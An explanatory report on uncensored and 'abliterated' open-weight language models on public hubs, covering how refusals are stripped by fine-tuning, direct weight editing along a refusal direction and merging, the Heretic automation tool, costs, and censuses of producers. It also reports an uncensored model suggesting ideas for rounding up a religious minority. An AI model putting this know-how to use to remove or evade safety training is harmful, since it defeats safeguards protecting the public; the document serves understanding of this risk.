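# Uncensored and abliterated versions of open-weight AI models on public model hubs

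## What is an uncensored version of an open-weight model?

An uncensored version of an open-weight AI model is an altered copy that answers requests the original would refuse. A developer such as Meta, Alibaba or Mistral trains a language model to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or bomb-making, then posts the model online for anyone to download. Somebody else downloads it, removes or weakens the refusals and uploads the result under a new name, often one that includes "uncensored" or "abliterated". Most of these uploads and downloads happen on Hugging Face, a public site that held over 2 million models of all kinds in September 2025, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025). Hugging Face is a model hub, a site that hosts model files for download, as are Ollama and the Chinese site ModelScope.

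### Weights and refusal training

In practical terms, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. WXXI News likened the weights to the knobs and dials on a machine in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR report. Training sets the weights, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the finished file.

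The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights. Some companies instead keep the weights on their own servers and let the public use the model only through an app or a paid interface, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong, since the developer tends to keep the training code and data private and may attach a restrictive licence, as Meta does with its Llama models. The difference hardly matters here, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and to change it. A derivative is any model that someone makes by altering, merging or repackaging another model's weights. The great majority of derivatives have nothing to do with refusals. For example, people adapt open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking.

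Developers train a model to refuse requests late in its development. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge from an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to decline anything. The developer then trains it to behave like an assistant, using demonstrations and human ratings of its answers. Part of this later training consists of examples in which the right answer to a harmful request is to decline. Many developers also write attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. Refusal training, as this stage is called here, is imprecise. The model still answers some harmful requests, and users complain that it refuses innocent ones.

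Refusal training gives a model a tendency to refuse certain requests, which is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Anyone who has the weights file can therefore alter that tendency, either by training the model further on examples that contain no refusals or by editing the weights directly, a technique known as abliteration.

### Why a developer cannot take a release back

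In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which people were downloading from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month when the paper was written. If someone had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

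The developer also cannot tell when or how someone uses a downloaded model, because requests to it never leave the user's machine. Every request to a hosted model passes through the company's servers, where staff can look for misuse and close accounts.

A hub can still delete a model from its own pages. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a determined one can look for a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere. Because weights cross borders easily, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the misuse of open-weight models among the risks that countries have a shared interest in managing. The developer's loss of control is also much of what people like about open weights. A user can keep sensitive data off other companies' servers, and an outside researcher can study the model's internals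 without asking permission.

### One model's path to a laptop

Mistral Small 24B, from the French company Mistral AI, is an ordinary open-weight model with 24 billion weights. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security research company 10a Labs, traces how an uncensored version of it was made. Venice.ai, a business that sells access to AI models, commissioned a version without refusals from the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of uncensored models. The creator combined further training with direct editing of the weights and published the result on Hugging Face as Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition. By Venice's own figure, the model refuses 2.2% of requests. An account that removes a model's refusals and publishes the result, as Dolphin's creator did, is a producer.

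The model was now public but awkward to run. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 24 billion weights take up about 48 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. Quantization shrinks the file by storing each weight less precisely, like rounding 3.14159 to 3.1. At 4 bits per weight, the model needs roughly 12 gigabytes. The rounding loses some accuracy, but Sokhansanj judges that quantized models generally remain good enough for most practical purposes.

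Accounts that had no part in removing the refusals made the smaller copies of the Venice edition. 10a Labs counted 73 repackaged copies from such accounts on Hugging Face. These accounts, called redistributors, convert models in bulk, often to a format called GGUF. GGUF lets a computer hold part of a model in its ordinary memory when the graphics card has too little of its own, though the model then runs more slowly.

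The last link is an application, such as a chat window or a coding assistant, that loads the file and passes text to it. Once the file is on the laptop, the application needs no internet connection. On GitHub, the main public site for sharing program code, 10a Labs found 77 projects that use either Venice's paid interface or the Dolphin-Venice model. They included chatbots, coding assistants, cybersecurity tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. The count does not separate projects that use Venice's servers from those that run the model locally.

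Mistral was not involved after the first upload. The later participants did not need to know one another either, and 10a Labs saw no sign that redistributors coordinate with the producers whose files they convert. If Hugging Face deleted the Venice edition, the 73 copies would remain until someone removed them too.

### What the word covers

"Uncensored" is a label used by the makers of these modified models, and people apply it loosely. Here it means a modified version of a model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed or greatly reduced, by any method.

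An uncensored version is different from a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play or a poem. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user meets the same refusals, and a company that hosts the model can train against the prompt once it notices. An uncensored model answers without such prompts. Sokhansanj therefore tested his sample almost entirely with plain, direct requests, since a clever prompt can get answers even from a model that still has its refusals. Each person who wants to jailbreak a model has to find or borrow a prompt that still works, while the producer of an uncensored model removes the refusals once for everyone who downloads it.

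Developers often publish a base model, which has been through pretraining but not refusal training, alongside the finished assistant. A base model may well produce harmful text, but it is not an uncensored version because it had no refusal training to remove. It also makes a poor assistant because it continues the user's text instead of answering it. 10a Labs likewise counts a model as an uncensored original only if someone has intentionally modified its safety behaviour.

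The word "uncensored" causes the most confusion when the censorship is political, because there it has its everyday meaning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and users soon found that it avoided subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained the model further to undo this and published the result as R1 1776, as The Decoder reported in *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Perplexity's team wrote, in a passage that eWeek quoted, that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". That aim was political and did not extend to requests for help with weapons or fraud, so R1 1776 is not an uncensored model in the sense used here.

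The two operations can be distinct even within one model. According to eWeek, Perplexity documented cases in which R1 refused a question and others in which it gave pro-Chinese answers. Removing the refusals could easily leave the slant, because the slanted answers were not refusals. Perplexity had to change the content of R1's answers on those subjects as well as whether it answered.

Models labeled uncensored vary widely in how they handle requests. Sokhansanj warns that they may still refuse some prompts, so testing is needed to learn how a particular model behaves. *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* describes a test of an early Dolphin model by a reporter for the technology site 404 Media. ChatGPT declined to provide a plan to round up a religious minority. The Dolphin model first explained why the request was wrong, then offered some ideas when the reporter pressed. Whether that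 counts as uncensored depends on how strictly the term is defined.

### Refusals are one safeguard among several

When a commercial chatbot doesn't answer a dangerous question, the model may have refused, or it may have lacked the information to answer. A separate program, called a filter, may also have blocked the question or the model's answer.

Filters are part of the service around a model, so they are not included when someone downloads the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues consider such tools valuable but add that users can trivially disable them. Comparing a hosted chatbot with an uncensored model on a laptop therefore mixes two changes, the missing refusals and the missing filters, and the uncensored model's producer is responsible only for the missing refusals.

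Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned. Developers can keep certain material, such as technical texts on pathogens, out of the training data. An uncensored model trained without any virology will still respond to a question about viruses, but the response may be nonsense. A high rate of compliance therefore does not show that a model's answers are good.

### A short history

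The first models to carry the label, in 2023, were fine-tunes, meaning existing models that had been trained further. Eric Hartford, the developer who also created Dolphin, published WizardLM-Uncensored. 404 Media describes its 7-billion-weight version as based on Meta's LLaMA. The New York Times was covering chatbots of this type by 3 July, and a summary by the First Amendment Coalition records fears at the time that they would increase the volume of child pornography, hate and lies. Hartford saw a different issue, writing, "This is about ownership and control." Hot Air's *The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots* (2023) repeats the line as quoted in the Times.

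In 2024, Arditi and colleagues published a paper showing that refusal in language models depends largely on a single pattern of internal activity. This made it possible to remove refusal by editing a model's weights, without retraining. Models edited this way, called abliterated models, began to appear on Hugging Face, with about 600 that year according to a count reported by WXXI News. Sokhansanj, who tracked uncensored models made by every method, found that their number grew fastest in the second half of 2024.

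Until late 2025, a producer needed some understanding of a model's internals. That November, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's program Heretic, which automates abliteration, came into use. 10a Labs found no Heretic models on Hugging Face in October and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new uncensored originals. Weidmann's reasons resemble Hartford's. He told NPR that he objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable.

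By May 2026 the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face had passed 6,000. Services that host uncensored models have also become more visible. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that offers many companies' models through one interface. In September 2026 the company Abliteration.ai opened a service for uncensored models, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Customers use altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, through a web browser or a programming interface, so they don't need to download a model or have a powerful laptop. The company presents the service as a tool for people who defend computer systems and need to imitate attackers. Customers can add their own moderation layer, but at launch the company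 had no robust check on who its customers were.

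## How do builders take refusals out of a model?

Producers remove refusals in three main ways. They train the model further on examples that never refuse a request, edit its weights directly, or blend it with a model that is already uncensored. They can also combine these methods, as Dolphin's creator did for the Venice edition.

### Further training

To train a language model, a developer gives it text and adjusts the weights slightly so that the model becomes more likely to produce that text. Fine-tuning does the same to a finished model, with far fewer examples. Each example usually pairs a request with the answer the model should give. Developers teach refusals partly this way, and builders can use the same procedure to remove them.

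In refusal-filtered fine-tuning, builders start with a collection of ordinary assistant conversations, remove those in which the assistant refuses, and train the model on the rest. Every remaining request has an answer, so the training makes the model more likely to answer requests in general. Some builders add harmful requests with full answers. Others supply two responses to the same request and train the model to favour the compliant one.

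Such training can remove many of a model's refusals with only a few examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on small sets of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then gave it 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5. The share of responses that received the worst grade rose from 0.3% before the extra training to 50% after training on 10 examples and 80% after 100. The researchers estimate that developers use thousands or even millions of examples to make a model safe in the first place.

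Training on harmless examples can also weaken refusals. Ten conversations that contained nothing objectionable, but cast the model as unconditionally obedient, raised the share of worst-graded responses from zero to as much as 72%. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on three widely used collections of harmless examples not designed to affect safety, and the share rose from below 1% to between 12% and 19%. They suggest that the model may lose some of its earlier training, or that training purely for helpfulness works against refusal. Someone who adapts a model to medical note-taking may therefore weaken its refusals by accident, though this report would not count the result as an uncensored model.

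These 2023 results, from a small model that is now old, showed that a little training can undo a lot of refusal training. They do not show how much training a current model would need.

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes much more memory than running the model does. Producers can avoid most of this extra memory use by training an adapter, a small set of additional numbers that modifies the effect of the original weights without changing them. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which describes changes to large tables of weights compactly. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. Multiplying a column of 1,000 numbers by a row of 1,000 numbers produces a table of the same size, but the column and row together contain only 2,000 numbers. A LoRA adapter consists of a few such column-and-row pairs for each table it modifies. The producer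 can publish the adapter as a small separate file or add it into the weights and publish the whole model.

### Editing the weights directly

Abliteration starts from the model's internal activity rather than from examples of good answers. While a model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a list of several thousand numbers, which successive stages of the model update. These numbers change with the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one request to the next. Just as two numbers can describe an arrow on a sheet of paper, several thousand can describe an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, so researchers call a pattern in the activity a direction.

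In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction linked to refusal in 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activity that harmful instructions produced and subtracted the average for harmless instructions. The result points from the model's typical activity on harmless instructions towards its typical activity on harmful ones.

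This difference might have been a by-product with no effect on the model's behavior, so the researchers tested whether it influenced refusals. When they added the direction to the models' activity during harmless requests, the models began to refuse them. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers erased the direction during 100 harmful requests, the models largely stopped refusing.

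In a toy model whose activity is two numbers, a harmful request might produce (3, 4). If the refusal direction points straight up, only the second number measures how strongly the refusal pattern is present. Erasing the direction sets that number to zero, so (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). For a harmless request, the activity might change only slightly, from (3, 0.2) to (3, 0). The later stages of the model then receive the same activity for both requests, so they answer both.

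In a real model, no single number in the list corresponds to refusal. The refusal direction is slanted, as (0.6, 0.8) would be in the toy model. An activity of (10, 5) is then the sum of (6, 8), which lies along the refusal direction, and (4, −3), which lies at right angles to it. Erasure removes only the (6, 8), which changes both numbers and leaves (4, −3).

The effect lasted only while someone intervened each time the model ran. Arditi and colleagues made it permanent by changing the weights that add to the activity so that they could no longer add anything along the refusal direction. In the version of the toy model where refusal points straight up, a part that used to add (1, 2) would now add (1, 0). They showed that this is mathematically equivalent to erasing the direction every time the model runs.

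The edit worked better on some models than others. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to roughly 75% to 84%. The edited Llama-2 70B did so for 63%, but for only 4% when the conversation opened with Meta's standard safety instructions. Something besides the erased direction could evidently still make that model refuse. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as proof that such a direction exists rather than a careful study of how best to find it.

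### Why so small an edit can be enough

Abliteration changes many of a model's weight matrices, subtracting from each one the product of a single column and a single row. This simple change can undo months of a developer's work, probably because refusal training leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining intact.

If refusal depends on a signal that passes from one part of the model to another, the edit only has to interrupt that signal, and the rest of the model works as it would with a harmless request. Several studies support this explanation. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites one in which training on human preferences left a model's ability to produce toxic text intact and taught the model to bypass it. Another estimated that the weights critical to safety make up about 3% of the total and are largely separate from those that make the model useful. Young adds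 that newer models may spread safety more widely.

Some jailbreaks appear to suppress the same refusal direction through the prompt alone. Arditi and colleagues examined a string of apparent gibberish that made a small Qwen model answer harmful requests when added to the end of them. The string almost eliminated the refusal direction from the model's activity, which then resembled its activity on harmless requests. A random string of the same length had no such effect. They tested only one model and one string, so the explanation may not apply to jailbreaks in general.

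Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, but acknowledge that it could represent something else, such as "harm" or "danger". In later experiments, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for refusal and for the harmfulness of a request, according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages. Some jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing even though its activity still marked the request as harmful. An abliterated model may likewise still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even though it answers both.

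### One direction or several?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. Instead of finding a direction by averaging, they had a computer adjust it step by step until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and erasing it made the model answer harmful ones, with as little effect as possible on everything else. Many different directions met these conditions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

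Some of these arrows formed what the researchers call a cone. Three such arrows are like the edges that meet at the tip of a pyramid, and any mixture of them points somewhere inside it. Every such mixture also controlled refusal. A cone could still be a single mechanism with a broad shape, so the researchers looked for directions that worked independently. They required that erasing either direction leave the other undisturbed throughout the model. Being at right angles doesn't guarantee this, because the later stages of a model mix their inputs, and erasing one direction can disturb another at right angles to it. The researchers found more than one direction that was independent in this stricter sense.

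This counts against refusal having exactly one location in the model, but it doesn't contradict the experiment in which erasing one direction stopped most refusals. Erasing one direction could be enough even if refusal depends on several, just as opening any one of several switches wired in series turns off a lamp.

Young's survey of the research includes mixed evidence on whether removing several refusal directions works better than removing one. Piras and colleagues reported that erasing several directions removed more refusal than erasing one. Joad and colleagues, by contrast, found that steering a model with different refusal directions gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. A study of Llama-3-8B reached an intermediate result, in which one dominant direction governed refusal and several weaker ones, including one connected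 with role-play, adjusted it.

Others suspect that refusal occupies a curved region that no set of directions describes well. Young notes that the only evidence for this so far is visualisations. A recent method called Arbitrary-Rank Ablation does not use directions. It adjusts the weights until harmful requests produce activity similar to that of harmless ones, while keeping the activity for harmless requests steady. In principle, it could remove refusal that has no single direction.

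Even a successful edit of that kind would not settle the dispute. Young points out that the methods also differ in the size of the edit and in what they optimise, so comparing them is not a clean test of where refusal lies. Refusals that survive a one-direction edit are no clearer as evidence, because the model may have other refusal directions, its later stages may compensate for the missing one, or the producer may have estimated the direction badly. The 2024 experiments do show that one direction was enough to remove most refusals from many models of that period. For producers, the dispute matters mainly when a model keeps refusing after a one-direction edit.

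### Merging

Merging combines the weights of two or more models without training any of them. The simplest version averages the weights, so a weight that is 0.8 in one model and 0.2 in another becomes 0.5 in the merged model. The models need matching layouts, and they usually descend from the same base model so that corresponding weights serve similar functions.

Merging can produce an uncensored model only if at least one of the parent models has already lost its refusals through training or direct editing. 10a Labs notes that producers use merging to add something the uncensored parent lacks, such as stronger reasoning. The merged model mixes its parents' behaviour, so a parent that still refuses can bring back some refusals.

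### What each method needs

The methods differ in what they require from the producer. The table compares them, assuming the producer starts with an ordinary open-weight model and, for merging, an uncensored one as well.

| | Further training | Abliteration | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Requests with answers; 10 to 100 harmful examples had large effects in Qi and colleagues' tests | Harmful and harmless requests, without answers | None |
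| Computing | Under $200 for a 70-billion-weight model in 2024, using an adapter | Under $5 for a 70-billion-weight model in 2024 | No training; enough memory to combine the files |
| Skill | Choosing examples and managing a training run | Understanding a model's internals, unless a program does the work | Choosing compatible models |
| Typical side effects | The model may pick up the style and mistakes of the examples, or lose other training | Usually small losses, with damage to behaviour that overlaps with refusal | A mixture of the parents' strengths and faults |

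The $200 figure comes from a team described in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, and the $5 figure comes from Arditi and colleagues. The teams did not set out to compare costs under the same conditions, so the gap is only a rough guide. Both sums are tiny beside the cost of training a model from scratch, but they leave out the producer's time. That time probably matters more for further training, where someone has to assemble the examples and check that the model has not deteriorated.

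Producers can avoid part of that work by using examples others have collected. 10a Labs found 178 datasets on Hugging Face that it classified as malicious and associated with removing safety behaviour. Abliteration needs less preparation because it uses requests to locate a pattern and doesn't need to show the model harmful answers. Since late 2025, the Heretic program has also spared producers most of the technical work.

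Further training can change more than refusals. For example, a producer can teach a model to write fiction in a certain style and remove its refusals in the same run. Abliteration doesn't teach the model anything new, so the edited model should otherwise resemble the original. That makes it the more natural choice for someone who objects only to a model's refusals.

Arditi and colleagues found that removing refusals changed scores little on most standard tests but consistently lowered them on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. Other researchers had seen a similar drop after removing refusals by further training. Part of the loss seems avoidable. It was 40% smaller on average with the direction that Wollschläger and colleagues found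 by searching, so imprecision in the original estimate must have caused some of it. Side effects can also appear on tasks that the original models never refused. Young cites a study in which abliterated models made more optimistic decisions on one such task.

### Which methods producers use

Abliteration now appears to be the most common method on Hugging Face. NCITE (2026), a US counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, published a brief on uncensored and abliterated models. WXXI News reported the centre's finding that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those whose safeguards were removed by other methods, but gave no percentages.

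10a Labs tried to identify how refusals had been removed from each of the 3,471 original uncensored models it found on Hugging Face. For 21% of them, or about 730 models, it found no indication of the method in the accompanying information. Another 17% were evidently abliterated, but 10a Labs could not tell with which tool. Because the method is unknown for about a fifth of the models, any exact split between abliteration and further training would be unreliable.

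Labels may also bias the count towards abliteration. Producers who use it often put "abliterated" in the model's name, which identifies the method. "Uncensored" describes only the result, so a model with that label could come from any of the three methods. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, instead traced which models people had made from others by fine-tuning, merging or compression. This approach can also find descendants with uninformative names.

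Merges are a smaller group. 10a Labs counted 547, or 4.4% of the repositories (pages that each hold a model or dataset) in its collection. That percentage understates how common merging is, because about two-thirds of the collection is compressed copies of existing models. Merges make up about 14% of originals and merges combined.

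## How many uncensored models are there, and who makes them?

In the most detailed count so far, 10a Labs found about 3,500 original uncensored models and more than 8,000 compressed copies on Hugging Face as of early March 2026. Other researchers and reporters have published totals between about 6,000 and 11,600, mostly differing because they counted different things.

### The 10a Labs census

To find candidates, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, associated with removing refusals. It also went through everything published by 15 accounts it already knew to be prolific. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and returned 17,727 repositories. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, then classified each one as an original uncensored model, a compressed copy, a merge, a dataset for removing safety behaviour, or an irrelevant result.

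GPT-5 rejected about 30% of the candidates as irrelevant, which left 12,360 repositories. Of these, 3,471 were originals, 8,164 were compressed copies, and the rest were merges and datasets. The number of originals is the better measure of how often people have removed a model's refusals, since compressing an uncensored model doesn't remove any more of them. But it is still a count of repositories, so the same weights uploaded twice are counted twice.

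There are about 2.4 compressed copies for each original, but they are spread unevenly. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average falls to just under two.

Nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often they were wrong. The nearest evidence comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, in which Lin and colleagues had an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the information accompanying 2,436 models and decide which were uncensored. Its answers matched the researchers' own labels 85% of the time, compared with 74% for a keyword search. GPT-5 is a stronger model, but its task was harder because it also had to tell originals from copies and merges. An error rate of even 10% could move several hundred repositories into or out of the originals, but it would not change the conclusion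 that there are thousands of them.

The census covers only Hugging Face. It leaves out ModelScope, private repositories, direct downloads and anything deleted before the search, so the total number of uncensored models is probably higher. The 12,360 repositories equal about 0.6% of the models Hugging Face held in September 2025.

### Why the counts differ

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories up to 9 September 2025. He too searched by keyword, but his list included "roleplay" and "unlock" as well as "uncensored" and "abliterated". A model trained to play fictional characters may match "roleplay" even though nobody has altered its refusals. Sokhansanj filtered out models that do not produce text, such as image generators, but he did not check each remaining model for missing refusals. His total also includes copies. At least 53.5% of the repositories contained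 files in GGUF, the format redistributors commonly use.

Lin and colleagues relied on how models were related rather than on keywords alone. They gathered 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets from Hugging Face, with data up to 1 July 2025, labelled some of them, and trained a program to label the rest using their descriptions and relationships. For example, one model's description didn't indicate whether it had safeguards but named a training dataset known to contain harmful material, so the program could infer that the model was probably uncensored.

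This method identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers tested 84 and judged them all uncensored. However, their definition covers any model without adequate safeguards, whether or not someone has removed them, so the list includes base models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-J, as well as Perplexity's R1 1776. None of these counts as uncensored in the sense used here.

About 75% of the 11,598 models were compressed copies. Lin and colleagues attributed 1,620 models to training or fine-tuning and 548 to abliteration. Their sum, 2,168, is much closer to 10a Labs' number of originals than one would expect from the two headline totals. The match is rough because the 1,620 may include some base models and the study goes back to 2022, two years before the census begins.

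Other counts rely on the labels that uploaders choose. WXXI News, for example, reported over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026. That figure probably includes copies, because 10a Labs had found only 3,471 originals made by any method up to early March. Without copies, producers would have had to publish more than 2,500 abliterated originals in under three months.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026, more than 6,500 models were tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic (a label for models made with the Heretic program), but does not say who counted them. This is about 500 more than the WXXI News figure from two months earlier, but it includes two more labels, so the difference does not measure growth over those two months.

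| Count | Total | Reaches | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 12,360, including 3,471 originals | Early March 2026 | Search results that GPT-5 judged relevant, with copies, merges and datasets |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | July 2025 | Models inferred from descriptions and relatives, with copies and some base models |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | September 2025 | Keyword matches, with copies and some role-play models |
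| WXXI News | Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Abliterated models only, probably with copies |
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags |

These totals don't form a reliable series for measuring growth. In date order, they would show the number of uncensored models falling by about 3,000 between July and September 2025, rising by almost 4,000 by March, then halving by May. The tenfold increase from 2024 that WXXI News reported is better evidence, because both of its figures cover the same kind of model on the same hub. But part of that increase may come from more producers adopting the word "abliterated", which was new in 2024.

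### The producers

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models, about 61% of whom had published only one. These single-model accounts made a little under a fifth of the original uncensored models, while 22 accounts made 31%, or about 49 each. The remaining half came from about 390 accounts that had typically published four or five models.

The 22 most prolific accounts made less than a third of the original uncensored models, so production doesn't depend on a handful of enthusiasts. Copying is more concentrated, and only 24% of producers also redistribute models.

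The prolific producers have different specialities. The account with 192 originals works mainly on Chinese models. Another used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days. A third has used refusal-filtered fine-tuning since January 2024, nearly two years before Heretic appeared.

It is harder to say who runs the accounts, because Hugging Face users do not have to identify themselves, one person can hold several accounts, and a team can share one. Judging by repository names, Sokhansanj thinks most accounts in his data belong to individual developers and small teams. The 1,303 accounts in his data include redistributors as well as producers.

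Some producers are businesses. Venice.ai paid for the uncensored version of Mistral Small described earlier, and Lin and colleagues found companies that had uploaded several series of models for offensive cybersecurity (attacking computer systems). No one has counted commercial and hobbyist producers separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

### The models they start from

Producers start from models that developers have released, usually finished assistants with refusal training. Of the modified models that 10a Labs found, 57% were made from Western models, 38% from Chinese ones and 1% from models developed elsewhere, such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. 10a Labs could not identify the origin of the other 4%.

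Where 10a Labs could identify the model, Meta's Llama family accounts for 52% of the Western group, Google's Gemma for 17% and Mistral's models for 15%. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese group. Across the whole collection, Llama and Qwen account for roughly 30% each.

Qwen caught up quickly. Chinese models were the basis of 1% of new repositories in the collection in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. The share has since moved between 43% and 51%. These percentages include copies, merges and datasets as well as originals, so some of the change may reflect what redistributors chose to convert.

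Sokhansanj found a similar shift with a different search. Qwen's share of his repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and Gemma's from 4.2% to 11.9%. Llama still accounted for about half of his whole collection. That estimate may be too high, because he assigned models to families partly by their tags and design, and other developers have built models on Llama's design.

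10a Labs attributes the rise of Chinese models to their availability, arguing that producers pick Qwen because so many people already use it. It also notes that prolific accounts have not all moved in the same direction. The account with 192 originals took 61% of its base models from Chinese families, but two other leading producers took 83% and 69% of theirs from Western ones. Sokhansanj adds that Qwen handles many languages well and has thorough fine-tuning documentation. Gemma's range of sizes may also have helped it, since producers could choose one to suit particular hardware. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them against each other.

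Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% to 1.4% of the repositories Sokhansanj studied, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. He suggests that producers found Phi's refusals harder to remove, perhaps because its specialised training for reasoning embeds them more deeply. A general loss of interest in Phi would also reduce uploads, so the decline is weak evidence that its safeguards are strong.

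Most uncensored models are small. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs census. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was 8.1 billion weights, with around 1,750 repositories, and there were smaller peaks near 3 billion and 13 billion. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8.1 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes, which fits on some consumer graphics cards. Compressed versions can run on phones.

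The typical uncensored model is therefore much weaker than the best open-weight models, but producers modify those too. Stokel-Walker found altered versions of GLM-5.3 and of Kimi K3.1, another leading Chinese model, on Hugging Face in November 2026. A count of repositories treats each of these the same as another version of a small Llama model, although their capabilities are very different.

### What Heretic changed

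Abliteration used to require expertise, but the program Heretic does it with a single command, according to 10a Labs, or two lines of instructions, according to WXXI News. Financial Times reporters used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware, according to their article, which The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

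Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that the job once took a better informed and more persistent person. The change was less abrupt than that suggests, because people without much expertise could already reuse someone else's work before Heretic. By July 2025, Lin and colleagues had found that 180 of their 548 abliterated models were credited to six ready-made scripts. Users still had to adapt a script to their model, and Heretic took over most of that task.

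Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic came into use in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. During those four and a half months, the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

10a Labs also found that people who used Heretic were more likely to make more than one model. About 49% of them stopped after one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. Heretic users made an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who used refusal-filtered fine-tuning. The difference is more striking because Heretic users had only a few months to make a second model. But the first people to try a new tool tend to be keen, and later users may make fewer models.

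### How much of the rise is due to Heretic?

The timing is good evidence that Heretic had a large effect. Heretic models made up more than half of the roughly 238 originals that 10a Labs found for November 2025, the program's first month. About 106 were made without it, slightly more than the earlier monthly average. That number should have fallen if Heretic had just replaced older methods.

Heretic accounts for only part of the increase. It produced 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If its share was about the same throughout the period, it produced around 180 of the 338 originals a month, which would be about three-quarters of the increase. The remaining 155 or so would have come from other or unknown methods, still well above the earlier average of 89.

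That fraction could be too high or too low. Without Heretic, some of its users would have uncensored the same model another way, so not every Heretic model is an extra one. But some of the originals whose method 10a Labs could not identify may be unlabelled Heretic models.

The earlier average of 89 may also be a poor baseline, because it covers almost two years and producers could have been publishing more than that by the autumn of 2025. Sokhansanj saw growth slowing by August 2025, which is some evidence against a surge already under way. He linked the slowdown to a shortage of notable new base models. His data include copies, though, and stop two months before Heretic's arrival.

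Deleted models also complicate the comparison, because 10a Labs dated repositories by when they were published but could only collect those that still existed. An uncensored model from early 2024 had two years in which its producer or Hugging Face might remove it, while one from February 2026 had a few weeks. Removals can be large; one account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had recorded its contents. Earlier removals would lower the counts for the months before Heretic and exaggerate the rise.

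Heretic may also have made uncensored models easier to find. Some producers put its name in the title or tags of their models, so a keyword search finds them. That search could miss a model whose producer used an older method and gave it an ordinary name.

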